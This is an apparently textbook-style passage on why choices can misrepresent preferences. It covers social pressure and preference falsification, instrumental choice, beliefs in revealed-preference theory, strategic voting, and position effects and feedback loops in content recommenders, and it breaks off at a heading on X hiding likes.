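An observer who knows the penalty for being seen can learn something from her choice. If she picks A, she must value it at least 8q more than B. If she picks B, he can conclude only that she does not value A more than 8q above B. She may prefer B, value the two equally or moderately prefer A. Choices that defy social pressure are therefore better evidence of a preference than choices that comply with it. For example, a devoted fan who values A at 15 will pick it in front of everyone, since 15 − 8 is still more than the 6 at which she values B.

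The observer also faces two practical difficulties. If he stands next to her, he becomes part of the audience and brings q close to 1. If he has a record of her choices but not of who was in the room, he will find that she took A on some evenings and B on others. He may then decide that she is indifferent, when in fact she has a firm preference and chose against it on the evenings when disapproving friends were there.

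### Why public choices can change suddenly

So far we have treated the penalty for being seen with A as fixed, but it usually depends on what everyone else is doing. It is easier to criticize a boss when half the office has already done so. Kuran uses the term "threshold" for the point at which a person changes her public preference.

Suppose ten people in an office publicly praise a weekly meeting that they all privately want to abolish. A critic loses one unit of reputation for each colleague who still praises the meeting, so if k of her nine colleagues have already spoken out, she would lose 9 − k units by joining them. If pretending causes her discomfort equivalent to losing e units, she speaks out when e is at least 9 − k. Her threshold is therefore 9 − e colleagues, so someone with e = 9 has a threshold of 0 and will speak first, while someone with e = 0 has a threshold of 9 and will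 speak last.

If the ten thresholds are the numbers 0 through 9, all ten people in the office end up complaining about the meeting. The person with a threshold of 0 complains first. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to complain, the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on.

Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone slightly more willing to pretend, whose threshold is 2. The thresholds are then 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. One person complains, but everyone else is waiting for at least two, so nobody joins her. A visitor would conclude that nine people out of ten like the meeting. Yet everyone still wants it gone, and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point in 1978 using the example of a hundred people on the verge of a riot.

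A small change can restart the process. Suppose an outspoken recruit replaces the person with a threshold of 9 in the second office and complains on her first day. There are still ten people, but now two are critics. Both people with a threshold of 2 speak up, which makes four critics, and soon everyone has complained.

Kuran (1989) used this logic in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why some major revolutions took everyone by surprise. People who come to dislike their government hide it while the opposition seems weak, so a government that looks secure can collapse after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size. His examples were France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. The article came out in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, and Kuran later applied the theory to the communist governments of Eastern Europe.

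The theory is difficult to test because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. Kuran accepts this and predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people. He says a theory that reliably forecast their timing would prove him wrong. A sudden change in public behaviour also doesn't by itself show that people had been hiding their views. They might have learned from the first protesters that conditions were worse than they thought, and changed their minds. Asking them afterwards may not help, since people who were content under the old government now have a reason to claim they always opposed it.

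### Dropping what another group adopts

Researchers can test the theory more directly with small everyday choices. People abandon some of these choices when others adopt them. For example, teenagers may drop a slang word once their parents start using it.

Berger and Heath (2008), in *Who Drives Divergence?*, studied this with a cancer charity's yellow wristbands. Their assistants went door to door in two dormitories at Stanford University and sold 38 wristbands in each. A week later they sold 36 more in a third dormitory, whose residents took part in extra academic activities and were known as the campus "geeks". The geeks lived across a courtyard from one of the first two dormitories and shared its dining hall. The other dormitory, on the far side of campus, served as a control.

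Before and after the geeks got their wristbands, different assistants ran a seemingly unrelated survey that asked students whether they had worn a wristband in the past two days. The number who said they had fell by 32% in the dormitory next to the geeks and by 6% in the control dormitory. The students next door rated the geeks as neutral in likeability but as less similar to themselves than residents of other dormitories were.

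The comparison involves only 36 students and one dormitory on each side, and the result is borderline significant (p = 0.05). Something else may have happened that week in the dormitory next door. Berger and Heath also acknowledge that the wristbands may have lost their appeal because they had become common. Above all, the study cannot show whether the students who took them off still liked them.

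A second experiment by Berger and Heath addresses that problem by comparing private and observed choices. They gave 76 undergraduates articles that appeared to come from the student newspaper. Some students read that undergraduates ate the most junk food on campus. Others read that graduate students did, a group the undergraduates liked but saw as different from themselves. A control group read nothing about junk food. The students then went to another room for a supposedly separate study and chose between pairs of products, such as an apple and a brownie, knowing that they would take one of their selections home. Some chose with no other participants in the room. Others chose in front of other participants and expected one of them to review their choices, form an impression of them and then meet them.

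Four of the nine pairs offered a choice between junk food and something healthier. When students chose in private, it made no significant difference which group the article had blamed. When others were watching, students who had read about graduate students took less junk food than those who had read about undergraduates (p = 0.03), and less than the control group. We would expect this if they still wanted the junk food but didn't want to be seen taking it. However, each condition had only about fifteen students, and the test of whether the article mattered more in public than in private gave p = 0.05.

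According to Berger and Heath's *Where Consumers Diverge from Others* (2007), people are more likely to avoid a group's tastes in music or hairstyles, which others treat as signs of identity, than in backpacks or stereos. In a later paper, Berger and Heath asked 132 Stanford undergraduates what percentage of another group would have to copy their preference before they would abandon it. For a hairstyle, the average answer was 54% for business executives, 72% for inner-city teenagers and 71% for Princeton students. For dish soap, the undergraduates said they would keep their favourite even if the whole group used it. These are predictions about imaginary cases, but they give some idea of where such thresholds might lie.

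### Products with an unwelcome label

Marketing researchers use the term "dissociative reference group" for a group that a person wants to avoid being associated with. The term is narrower than "out-group", which covers any group the person doesn't belong to. For example, Norwegians are an out-group for most people, but few people would decide against buying a sweater because Norwegians wear it.

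In a 2006 experiment, Katherine White and Darren Dahl asked people to imagine that they wanted steak but weren't very hungry. The menu offered a 12-ounce "House Cut" and a 10-ounce steak, labeled "Chef's Cut" for some people and "Ladies' Cut" for others. The blog post *Not Hungry?* (2007) reports that 47% of the men picked the smaller steak when it was called the Chef's Cut, and far fewer did when it was called the Ladies' Cut. Berger and Heath add that men avoided the Ladies' Cut especially when they expected others to see their choice. They doubt that any man feared being taken for a woman, and suggest that the men worried about seeming less masculine.

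The steak is the same size under either name, so size cannot explain why men avoided it when the label changed. Some of the men who ordered the 12-ounce steak must have preferred the 10-ounce one. A restaurant owner who looked only at orders for the Ladies' Cut would underestimate how many men want a smaller steak.

White and Dahl (2007), in *Are all Outgroups Created Equal?*, found that dissociative groups, the ones people want to avoid being associated with, had a greater influence than other out-groups on people's choices, their evaluations of products and whether they felt a brand reflected who they were. How strongly people avoided products associated with a dissociative group also depended on how much they identified with their own group and whether they had just been reminded of it.

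### Giving up money to avoid saying thank you

Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues (2020), in *Political Identity*, measured how much money people would give up to avoid a political association. In July 2013, they recruited 1,152 men aged 18 to 35 in three Pakistani cities and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. Each man then received a form offering him a bonus if he ticked a box thanking the funder for its generosity. He could tick another box to decline the bonus and still keep the 300 rupees he had earned for taking part.

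The forms varied in three ways. The funder was either the US government or the Lahore University of Management Sciences, a leading Pakistani university. The bonus was either 100 or 500 rupees, at a time when a manual worker earned about 400 to 500 rupees a day. The form either promised privacy or implied that other participants would see who accepted. Each of the eight conditions had 144 men. The table shows the share who refused the bonus.

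| Bonus | US government, private | US government, observed | University, private | University, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rupees | 25.2% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 11.1% |
| 500 rupees | 9.7% | 14.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |

In private, a quarter of the men turned down 100 rupees from the US government. Some people dislike taking extra money from anyone, so Bursztyn and colleagues also tested offers from the university. After subtracting the share of men who refused the university's money, they estimate that 16.8% refused because the money came from the US government.

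These men were probably expressing more than a dislike of foreigners or of governments. About 15% of those who accepted the American money later reported a negative view of the US government, compared with about 70% of those who refused it. Negative views of the Japanese government were almost equally common in the two groups, at 13% and 17%. The men who refused also did not think they were joining a mass protest. Half of them guessed that at least 87% of the other participants had accepted.

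Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the private offer in Lahore in 2015. They visited men at home, let them answer on a tablet, and added a random amount to each payment so that the interviewer who paid them couldn't tell who had accepted. Of the 611 men who received the offer, 34% refused 100 rupees. This experiment had no university offer, so we should compare the 34% with the 25.2%, not the 16.8%.

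Fewer of these men refused the 100 rupees for thanking the United States when they expected others to see their choice. The gap between refusal rates for American and university money fell by 10.9 percentage points (p = 0.047). Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the men who disliked the United States knew they were in a minority and wanted to fit in. If so, men who accepted in public but would have refused in private were falsifying their preferences, and social pressure led them to associate themselves with a government they disliked.

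This part of the result deserves some caution because, when the bonus was 500 rupees, the difference in refusals between the American and university offers was about the same in private as in public. This might be because few men turned down 500 rupees even in private, so few could change their behaviour. It might also mean that the effect at 100 rupees was partly luck. But the experiment may also understate the effect of an audience. To protect the participants, the researchers never made anyone's choice public, and some men may have guessed this because every form went back into an envelope.

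People sometimes avoid an association even when nobody else will know about it, as the men who refused in private did. Bursztyn and colleagues think these men were protecting their view of themselves. The men had no audience to please, so they were not falsifying a preference in Kuran's sense.

### Whether the avoider has changed her taste

A sceptic could say that the students who stopped wearing their wristbands no longer liked them. Preferences do sometimes change in this way. Someone who hears a favourite song at a rally for a party he despises may stop enjoying it even at home. His private preference has then changed, so he is being sincere when he skips the song.

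The junk-food experiment gives some evidence against this explanation. If reading about graduate students had made brownies less appealing, the undergraduates should have taken fewer in private too, but they didn't. With so few students, though, Berger and Heath could have missed a small change in taste.

In other cases, the choice is instrumental, and neither a change of taste nor falsification explains it. Berger and Heath give the example of heavy-metal fans, whose T-shirts help them find people who share their interests. If fashionable people start wearing the same T-shirts because they go well with a black jacket, a fan may stop wearing his. He likes the design as much as ever and isn't hiding his love of heavy metal, but the T-shirt is no longer useful for meeting other fans.

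People who avoid a product may even be trying to give an accurate impression of themselves. For example, an undergraduate might take an apple so that nobody will think she is like a graduate student. Her choice could convey something true about what kind of person she is, and an observer might learn a lot about her social life from it, but it would still give a false impression of what she would rather eat.

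Kuran agrees that falsification can change private preferences in the long run. People who pretend to support a policy also have to hide the facts and arguments against it, so their children hear only the case for it and may grow up supporting it sincerely. He expects this mainly where people depend on others for information, as they do with trade policy. It is less likely where they can judge from experience, as the student at the party can when she listens to the rock band.

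### Comparing private with observed choices

The natural way to detect falsification is to offer the same options with and without an audience. In the numerical example, this means comparing q = 0 with q = 1. If she takes A in private and B when others are watching, the audience changed her choice, and her private choice is the better guide to her ranking. Researchers can observe the same person in both settings, or randomly assign people to choose in private or in public.

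Someone who chooses twice may stick with her first answer to look consistent. Randomly assigning people to choose with or without an audience avoids this problem, but it measures only the audience's net effect. If refusals fall from 25 in a hundred to 17, the audience might cause 8 people to switch to accepting, or it might cause 14 to switch to accepting and 6 to refusing. To estimate what the men who gave in to the pressure believed about everyone else, Bursztyn and colleagues assume that nobody switched to refusing. They cannot check this assumption, because each man chose only once.

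People must also believe that their choices are private. Even when other participants cannot see a choice, the researcher usually can, and the random payments in Lahore were one way around this. Another is a list experiment, in which half the participants see, for example, four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Participants report only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of the group agrees with the sensitive statement. This method lets participants keep their own view of the sensitive statement private, but it also prevents the researcher from studying which participants agree with it.

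The comparison is harder to interpret when someone chooses the same thing in both conditions. She might take B both times because she likes it better, or because she is concerned about what the choice would tell her about herself. Economists and psychologists call the second motive self-signalling. People judge their own character partly by what they do, so someone may avoid an option because taking it would make her feel like a person she doesn't want to be.

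We can add this to the example. Suppose that taking A costs her an amount s in self-image, whether or not anyone sees her. She now picks B when

8q + s > 4.

If s is 3, she takes A when she is certain no one will see her, but switches to B once the chance of being seen exceeds one in eight. If s is 5, she takes B even in complete privacy. A researcher who compared her private and public choices would then find no difference and conclude that she likes B more, although, self-image aside, she still values A at 10 and B at 6. She isn't falsifying a preference, since she would make the same choice without any social pressure, but her choice doesn't reliably show which option she would enjoy more.

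Varying the payment can show how much money people will give up to protect their self-image. In private, 25.2% of the Pakistani men refused 100 rupees from the US government and 9.7% refused 500. Since Bursztyn and colleagues assigned the amounts at random, this suggests that about three in five of those who would refuse the smaller sum would accept the larger one. These men wanted the money, but 100 rupees was not enough to outweigh the discomfort of saying thank you.

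Another way to find out what someone prefers is to take the decision away from them. Suppose a man is eating alone and a waiter brings him the Ladies' Cut, a smaller steak, by mistake. He can eat it without having chosen it, and if he is pleased with the size, he probably wanted the smaller steak all along.

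## Instrumental choice: choosing something for what it leads to

A patient who gets a filling only because she wants to keep the tooth is making an instrumental choice. She doesn't enjoy the drilling, and she isn't trying to impress anyone. She would readily admit that she would rather be at home.

People often choose things for what they lead to. They set alarms, queue for passports and buy gifts that they wouldn't want for themselves. Some viewers click on a video only to change what a site shows them later. An observer therefore can't assume that people enjoy everything they choose.

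### Preferring a thing for itself or for its results

Philosophers call a preference intrinsic if the person has no further reason for it, and extrinsic if she does. For example, a man who prefers swimming to running just because he likes it more has an intrinsic preference. If he prefers it because his doctor told him it is easier on the knees, his preference is extrinsic. The distinction comes from Georg Henrik von Wright's 1963 book on the logic of preference. In *Changing for the Better*, Liu (2008) examines what reasons people have for their preferences and how those preferences change, two questions that von Wright left aside.

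People can prefer something for reasons other than what it leads to. A shopper may prefer a coat because it is woollen, which is a property of the coat rather than a result of it. We follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in using "extrinsic" more narrowly, for preferences that a person derives from her other preferences and her beliefs about what leads to what.

The encyclopedia's example is a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop preferring the toothpaste, even though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever. In general, an option becomes more attractive to her as she comes to think it more likely to have a result she wants.

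Some preferences depend on beliefs without being instrumental. How much someone wants to win a trip to Florida depends on the weather she expects there, because the weather affects how good the trip would be. But she doesn't think that winning the trip will bring sunshine, whereas someone who chooses a toothpaste for its fluoride expects the fluoride to protect her teeth.

A person may not rank raw materials such as wood and bricks at all until he knows what he will use them for. Suppose a man takes wood in January for a cold stove and bricks in April for a garden wall. In both months he prefers a warm house to a cold one and a finished wall to an unfinished one, though a neighbour might think that his tastes have changed.

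Economists have tried to handle such cases with household production functions, which describe how much warmth, shelter or other benefit a household gets from the goods it buys. An economist who knew these functions could infer the man's ranking of the results from his purchases. According to the encyclopedia, though, the functions are very difficult to determine. In this case, the economist would need to know about the stove, the draughts and the plans for the garden.

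The wood is a pure means if the man wants it only for heat. Many cases are mixed. A woman may cycle to work both because it gets her there and because she enjoys cycling. An observer who infers that she prefers cycling itself to taking the bus is right if she would still cycle when the bus was just as quick and cheap. If she would take the bus in that case, he is wrong about her ranking of the two journeys, even though she enjoys cycling a little.

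An end can also be a means to something else. The student who watches a dull lecture to pass an exam may want to pass only because a university requires it for admission. If the university admitted her without the exam, she would no longer care about passing it or watching the lecture.

### Calculating the value of an act

Decision theorists have a formula for how much an act is worth to someone who is unsure what it will lead to. For each possible outcome, they multiply its probability, given that she performs the act, by its utility, a number that represents how good the outcome is in her eyes. They then add up the results:

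value of act a = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The formula needs numbers to weigh a small chance of something very good against a large chance of something fairly good. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to derive these numbers from a person's preferences between lotteries. Suppose we give her best outcome a utility of 10 and her worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 6.

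Suppose that a student with an exam tomorrow values passing at 10 and failing at 0. She can watch a lecture, which she dislikes (−3), or a comedy, which she enjoys (2). She thinks that she has a 90% chance of passing if she watches the lecture and a 10% chance if she watches the comedy. If the value of the evening simply adds to the value of the exam result, then

lecture: 0.9 × (10 − 3) + 0.1 × (0 − 3) = 6

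comedy: 0.1 × (10 + 2) + 0.9 × (0 + 2) = 3

Both totals include 1 for the 10% chance of passing that she has whatever she watches. Without that 1, the lecture is worth 5 to her and the comedy 2. Counting only what the lecture adds gives the same answer more quickly. The lecture raises her chance of passing by 0.8, which is worth 8, and her boredom subtracts 3.

She therefore watches the lecture. Once the exam is over, another lecture is worth −3 and another comedy is still worth 2, so she watches the comedy. Her opinion of lectures and comedies has not changed.

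A retired man with no exam watches the lecture because he enjoys it. He values it at 5 and the comedy at 2, so he makes the same choice as the student. An observer could not tell them apart even by measuring how strongly each wants to see the lecture, because for both it is worth 3 more than the comedy. If the site charged for the lecture, each would accept the same loss of utility to watch it.

### Removing the end

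The observer can tell the student from the retired man by offering both another choice between a lecture and a comedy after the exam. The lecture should be new, because someone who enjoyed the first one may not want to watch it twice. The retired man chooses the lecture over the comedy again, while the student now chooses the comedy.

If the student switches to a comedy after the exam, the observer learns that she would not have chosen the lecture without the exam, but not whether she dislikes lectures. A classmate who mildly enjoys lectures but prefers comedies would also switch. To tell the two apart, the observer has to offer each of them a choice between a lecture and nothing.

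| Viewer | Value of a lecture in itself | Before the exam: lecture or comedy | After the exam: lecture or comedy | After the exam: lecture or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | −3 | lecture (5 against 2) | comedy | nothing |
| Classmate | 1 | lecture (9 against 2) | comedy | lecture |
| Retired man, no exam | 5 | lecture (5 against 2) | lecture | lecture |

Instead of waiting for the student's goal to disappear, the observer can sometimes break the connection between the lecture and the result while leaving the lecture unchanged. He can correct a belief, for example by telling her that the exam won't cover the lecture. He can also give her what she wants in another way. If her teacher hands out notes that alone raise her chance of passing to 90%, and the lecture would add nothing to them, she has no reason to sit through it.

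This test depends on how well the observer guesses the chooser's goal. Suppose the student keeps watching lectures after the exam because her parents pay her to. An observer who thought the exam was her only reason would conclude that she enjoys them. Other possible explanations are that she is preparing for next year's course or has got into the habit of putting on a lecture after dinner.

She might also have come to like lectures. An older version of the preferences entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar possibility, using the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a rich man who grew up poor and still has an aversion to luxury goods. If he avoids them because he believes they will use up his money, he should lose the aversion when he realizes how much he can afford. But what began as a sensible precaution may have become part of his character, so that he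 may still not want a luxury he knows he can afford. Once the original reason is gone, an observer can see whether the man's aversion still depends on it, but not whether it once did.

An observer can also mispredict someone's choice because he has seen that person choose only when a particular end was absent. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) discusses an example by the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste. The next day she drinks tea, because she has an important meeting and thinks coffee would make her more nervous. As Beck points out, someone who had watched her only on days without important meetings could explain all her choices by a simple preference for coffee. He would be right that she prefers the taste of coffee, but would predict the wrong drink on the morning of a meeting.

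### Why an observer needs to know what people believe

The student's choice depends on what she believes as well as on what she wants. If she thought the lecture would raise her chance of passing by only 0.4, watching it would be worth 4 − 3 = 1 to her, and she would watch the comedy instead, even though she would value passing, the lecture and the comedy the same as before. With these values, she watches the lecture only if she thinks it adds more than 0.5 to her chance of passing.

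The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses facts of this kind in a general argument about preferences. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), he argues that preferences are subjective states that determine choices only in combination with beliefs. He is opposing behaviourism, the view that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. He quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who write that in the standard approach the terms "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Hausman thinks they misdescribe their own discipline, because economists rely on a mental notion of preference and could not do without it.

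It is unclear how many economists are behaviourists. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call behaviourism the dominant orthodoxy in economics, but most economists have not followed Samuelson in eliminating mental states.

The argument from belief, which Beck also sets out, has three premises:

1. If preferences were only patterns in choices, then information about a person's choices would be enough to tell us what she prefers.
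2. What a person chooses depends on what she believes about her options as well as on how she ranks them.
3. People with different rankings can therefore make the same choices if their beliefs differ too, so information about choices is not enough to tell us what someone prefers.

It follows that preferences are not just patterns in choices.

False beliefs provide the clearest support for the second premise. In another of Thoma's examples, which Beck retells, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what she does next time. Beck also describes a diner who picks the falafel because he wants a vegetarian meal and believes falafel is vegetarian. If he believed it contained meat, he would order something else, although his preferences would be the same.

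The argument holds even when people's beliefs are true. Sam's false belief makes it easy to see that her choice depended on a belief, but the student's choice also depends on a belief, which may be true.

Behaviourists usually reply by rejecting the first premise. They hold that "preference" is a technical term in economics for what someone chooses in particular circumstances, which can include their beliefs. On this view, "the diner prefers falafel to kebab" means that he chooses falafel when he believes that the dish in front of him is falafel and that it is vegetarian.

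The philosopher Francesco Guala objects that this reply brings back the mental states that behaviourists wanted to remove. Behaviourists could try to define beliefs by behaviour too, but this would be circular, because an observer can infer a person's beliefs from behaviour only if the observer already knows the person's preferences. For example, a woman who leaves her umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or she may expect rain and enjoy getting wet.

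Thoma has a better reply on the behaviourist's behalf. She allows economists to talk about beliefs but not about motives. She thinks an economist should describe each option as the chooser believes it to be, and should mention a feature whenever the chooser would choose differently if she believed it was absent. The economist would then say that Sam chose a spoonful of avocado cream, and that the student chose a lecture that would help her to pass but turned down a lecture after the exam that would not. The economist can say all this without saying why Sam or the student made those choices.

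Beck replies that Thoma hasn't explained why an economist should mention some features and leave out others. The obvious explanation is that people care about certain features, and so choose differently when those features are missing. If so, an economist who follows Thoma's rule is using information about motives without calling it that.

Thoma could answer that an economist can learn which features matter by changing them one at a time and watching what people do, without any theory about why they matter. The disagreement would then be partly about what economists should mean by "preference". But even on Thoma's view, an observer needs to know what the chooser believes, and usually can't learn that from a record of clicks or purchases.

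Even if an observer knows the student's beliefs, her choice may not reveal her preferences. Suppose she thinks the lecture will raise her chance of passing by 0.8. She may value passing at 10 and the lecture itself at −3, or she may not care about passing and value the lecture itself at 5. Both fit her choice and her belief. In *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, Berneman (2016) also argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we could take beliefs as given. He thinks that preferences and beliefs may both be necessary for a choice but are not sufficient.

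### Strategic voting

The problem is especially clear in game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people do. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, says that attempts to apply revealed preference to games show particularly vividly why economists cannot avoid referring to subjective states. Players have preferences between outcomes, but no player can choose an outcome alone. Beck illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each player's ranking of the four possible outcomes explains why she defects, but she cannot choose between those outcomes.

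A voter in an election can choose whom to vote for but not who wins. Suppose she ranks three candidates A ≻ B ≻ C, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If she thinks A has no chance, she may vote for B to keep C out. This is called strategic voting.

The formula shows why she does it. Say that a win for A is worth 10 to her, a win for B is worth 6 and a win for C is worth 0. Her vote matters only if the result is extremely close. She thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a vote for B would make B win instead of C, and a one-in-a-million chance that a vote for A would make A win instead of C. If we ignore the tiny chance of a close finish between A and B, then compared with staying at home,

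a vote for B is worth 0.001 × 6 = 0.006

a vote for A is worth 0.000001 × 10 = 0.00001

B is therefore the better vote by far. She would vote for A only if she thought her chance of tipping the election to A was more than 60% of her chance of tipping it to B.

Now suppose there are 100 voters. A is the first choice of 17, all of whom rank B second. If everyone voted for their first choice, C would win with 43 votes. Instead, 12 of A's supporters vote for B, who wins.

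| Candidate | Voters who rank this candidate first | Votes received |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 52 |
| C | 43 | 43 |

An observer who assumes that everyone voted for their favourite will conclude that a majority like B best, when only 40 do. He will also think that A has 5 supporters instead of 17. He will get the order of A and B backwards for the 12 who switched. But he will be right that these 12 prefer B to C, and B is more popular than C, since at least 57 of the 100 voters rank B higher.

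The five people who stayed with A may rate A's chances higher than the other voters do. They may also get some satisfaction from expressing their real view, like the people in Kuran's account who speak out from integrity. If voting for A is worth 0.01 to someone in itself, this outweighs the 0.006 she could get by voting for B. Her vote is then hardly instrumental, and it is better evidence of her favourite than the votes of the 12 who switched are of theirs.

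The strategic voter's choices can also violate the weak axiom. If C withdraws, she no longer needs to keep C out, so she votes for A. She picks A from {A, B} but B from {A, B, C}, and no single ranking of the options on the ballot explains both votes. Yet her ranking of the candidates is complete and transitive, and stays the same throughout. Like the visitor whose friend offered him cocaine, she has a good reason to choose differently when the menu changes.

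Once C withdraws, the voter no longer has to keep C out, just as the student has no reason to watch the lecture once the exam is over. Researchers can't usually remove a candidate from an election, but they can ask voters whom they would appoint if the decision were theirs alone. Some voting systems also make it easier to support a favourite. Under approval voting, for example, people can vote for as many candidates as they like, so our voter could support both A and B.

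If nobody asks, the mistaken inference can affect later elections. Suppose that by the next election 40 voters rank A first, 35 rank C first and 25 rank B first. A would now win if everyone voted for their favourite. But A's supporters remember that A got only five votes last time, so 30 of the 40 vote for B again. B wins with 55 votes to C's 35 and A's 10. Newspapers report another poor result for A, which gives A's supporters more reason to think that A cannot win.

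## Content feeds: position, visible likes and clicks meant to steer

In the election example, one poor result for A made another more likely. A content feed can produce this kind of loop within hours, because the platform uses clicks to decide which items people can click next. Some of those clicks come from people who don't mind which item they get. Other people hold back a like because someone might see it, or give a thumbs-up to a song they dislike in the hope of hearing better ones later.

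### Why items at the top get more clicks

People click an item more often when it is near the top of a list. Researchers call this a position effect and first studied it closely in search engines. In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues recorded students' eye movements as they read pages of Google results. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. When the researchers secretly swapped the two, the students still tended to click the one on top.

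A position effect can have several causes. A person may never look at the lower items, so they weren't really among her options. She may believe that the site puts the best items first, like the tourist who takes a full restaurant as a sign of good food. Or she may look at two items, find them equally good and pick the upper one because it is closer. She is indifferent only in the last case. Eye-tracking can show whether she looked, but not whether she trusted the order or was indifferent.

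Engineers describe these habits with click models, which predict clicks from an item's appeal and its position. In the cascade model, a user reads from the top, clicks the first satisfactory result and stops. If two equally appealing results each have a 70% chance of satisfying her, she clicks the first 70% of the time but the second only 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. Nick Craswell and colleagues tested the model on search results in 2008 and found that it best explained the effects of position near the top of the page.

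### Correcting for position

Suppose a viewer is indifferent between videos A and B but always clicks one of them, and 70% of the time she picks the one on top. If a site always puts A on top, 100 sessions will produce about 70 clicks on A and 30 on B, and an engineer who reads the log will think she prefers A.

He can avoid this mistake by randomising the order. A is then on top in about 50 sessions, where it gets 35 clicks, and underneath in the other 50, where it gets 15. If he can't change the order, he can divide each video's clicks by the probability that an indifferent viewer clicks in that position.

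| Method | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Count clicks with A always on top | 70 | 30 |
| Count clicks with the order randomised | 35 + 15 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 |
| Keep A on top and divide by the position probability | 70 / 0.7 = 100 | 30 / 0.3 = 100 |

Division also works for a viewer who is not indifferent, as long as taste and position act independently. Suppose she would click B three times for every two clicks on A if position had no effect. Being on top multiplies a video's odds of a click by 7/3, so with A on top, its odds are 7/3 × 2/3 = 14/9. In 230 sessions, A gets 140 clicks and B gets 90. The raw counts wrongly rank A above B, but the corrected scores are 140 / 0.7 = 200 for A and 90 / 0.3 = 300 for B, which matches the original ratio of two to three.

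The engineer still has to find out that the position probability is 0.7. He can't learn this from sessions in which A was always on top, because a viewer who ignores position and likes A more could produce the same 70 clicks. He needs some sessions with the order swapped. Dividing by a small probability also magnifies the effect of chance. If people click whatever is fiftieth in a feed once in a thousand sessions, a single stray click there counts as 1,000.

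An even split under random ordering can mean that viewers are indifferent, or that half of them love A and the other half love B. The engineer can tell which by looking at each viewer's clicks over several sessions. A fan of A will keep clicking it when it moves down the list, even though clicking B would take less effort, whereas an indifferent viewer will click whichever video is on top. Moving A down works like the small bonus in the small-improvement test, because it makes B slightly more attractive without changing either video.

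### How a ranking can confirm itself

Now suppose that the site puts whichever video has more clicks on top. The viewer is again indifferent, and A takes an early lead by chance. While A is on top, it gets 70% of the clicks, so its lead tends to grow. If B is n clicks behind, the chance that it ever catches up is (3/7)ⁿ, which is about 1 in 5,000 for a lead of ten clicks. If B had taken the early lead, the site would have treated B as the better video with the same confidence.

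The loop can even preserve a mistake about someone with a real preference. The viewer who favours B by three to two still gives A 14 clicks out of every 23 when A is on top. Once A is ten clicks ahead, B's chance of ever catching up is (9/14)¹⁰, or about 1.2%. More data won't help the engineer, because nearly all of it will come from sessions with A on top.

Large recommenders predict each user's behaviour from many signals and often correct for position, but they can still learn from behaviour that the user's taste did not cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' responses to the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. Users' engagement stayed different after the campaign ended.

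The campaign may have introduced users to things they turned out to like, so the recommender had not necessarily misread their preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* suggests that platforms could use campaigns to discover such hidden tastes, which a recommender can't do if it never tries anything new. In simulations by Facebook (2021), recommendations amplified users' existing preferences most when the system chose items with little randomness.

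### Autoplay

Autoplay takes the position effect a step further, because the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. Suppose the video that starts is worth 4 to her, another video is worth 5, and finding the other one would take effort that costs her 2. She lets the first video run, since switching would leave her with only 3. In general, if c is the cost of switching, letting a video play shows only that

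value of this video ≥ value of the best alternative − c.

Someone who stops the video and looks for another gives better evidence of her preferences, because the alternative must be worth at least c more to her. A platform that counts every autoplayed video as a choice gives the weaker evidence as much weight as a deliberate click.

In a 2024 study, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had Netflix users turn autoplay off and found that they watched less per day and in shorter sessions. Some of the extra viewing with autoplay on may have come from people who didn't mind whether they watched another episode, and some may have come from the impulsive "system 1" in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a drop in viewing time alone.

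### Likes that other people can see

Until June 2024, anyone could look up which posts a user of X, formerly Twitter, had liked. This sometimes caused embarrassment, as in 2017, when an account linked to a US senator liked a pornographic post and he blamed a staff member's mistake. Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024) quotes X's director of engineering, Haofei Wang, who wrote that many people avoided liking "edgy" content because they feared trolls or wanted to protect their public image.

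In Kuran's terms, someone who enjoys a post but holds back a like is usually censoring herself. If she likes her manager's dull post so that he will think she enjoyed it, she is falsifying her preference. Both behaviors make her likes a less accurate guide to what she enjoys, so a recommender that learns from them may show her too few of the posts she enjoys and too many by her manager.

Follows carry a similar risk on platforms where anyone can see who follows whom. *"I like them, but won't 'like' them"*, a 2016 study by Ben Marder and colleagues, looks at political parties on Facebook. A supporter who avoids following her party may still read its posts every day, so her reading time can be a better guide to her interests than her public follows.

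### What happened when X hid likes

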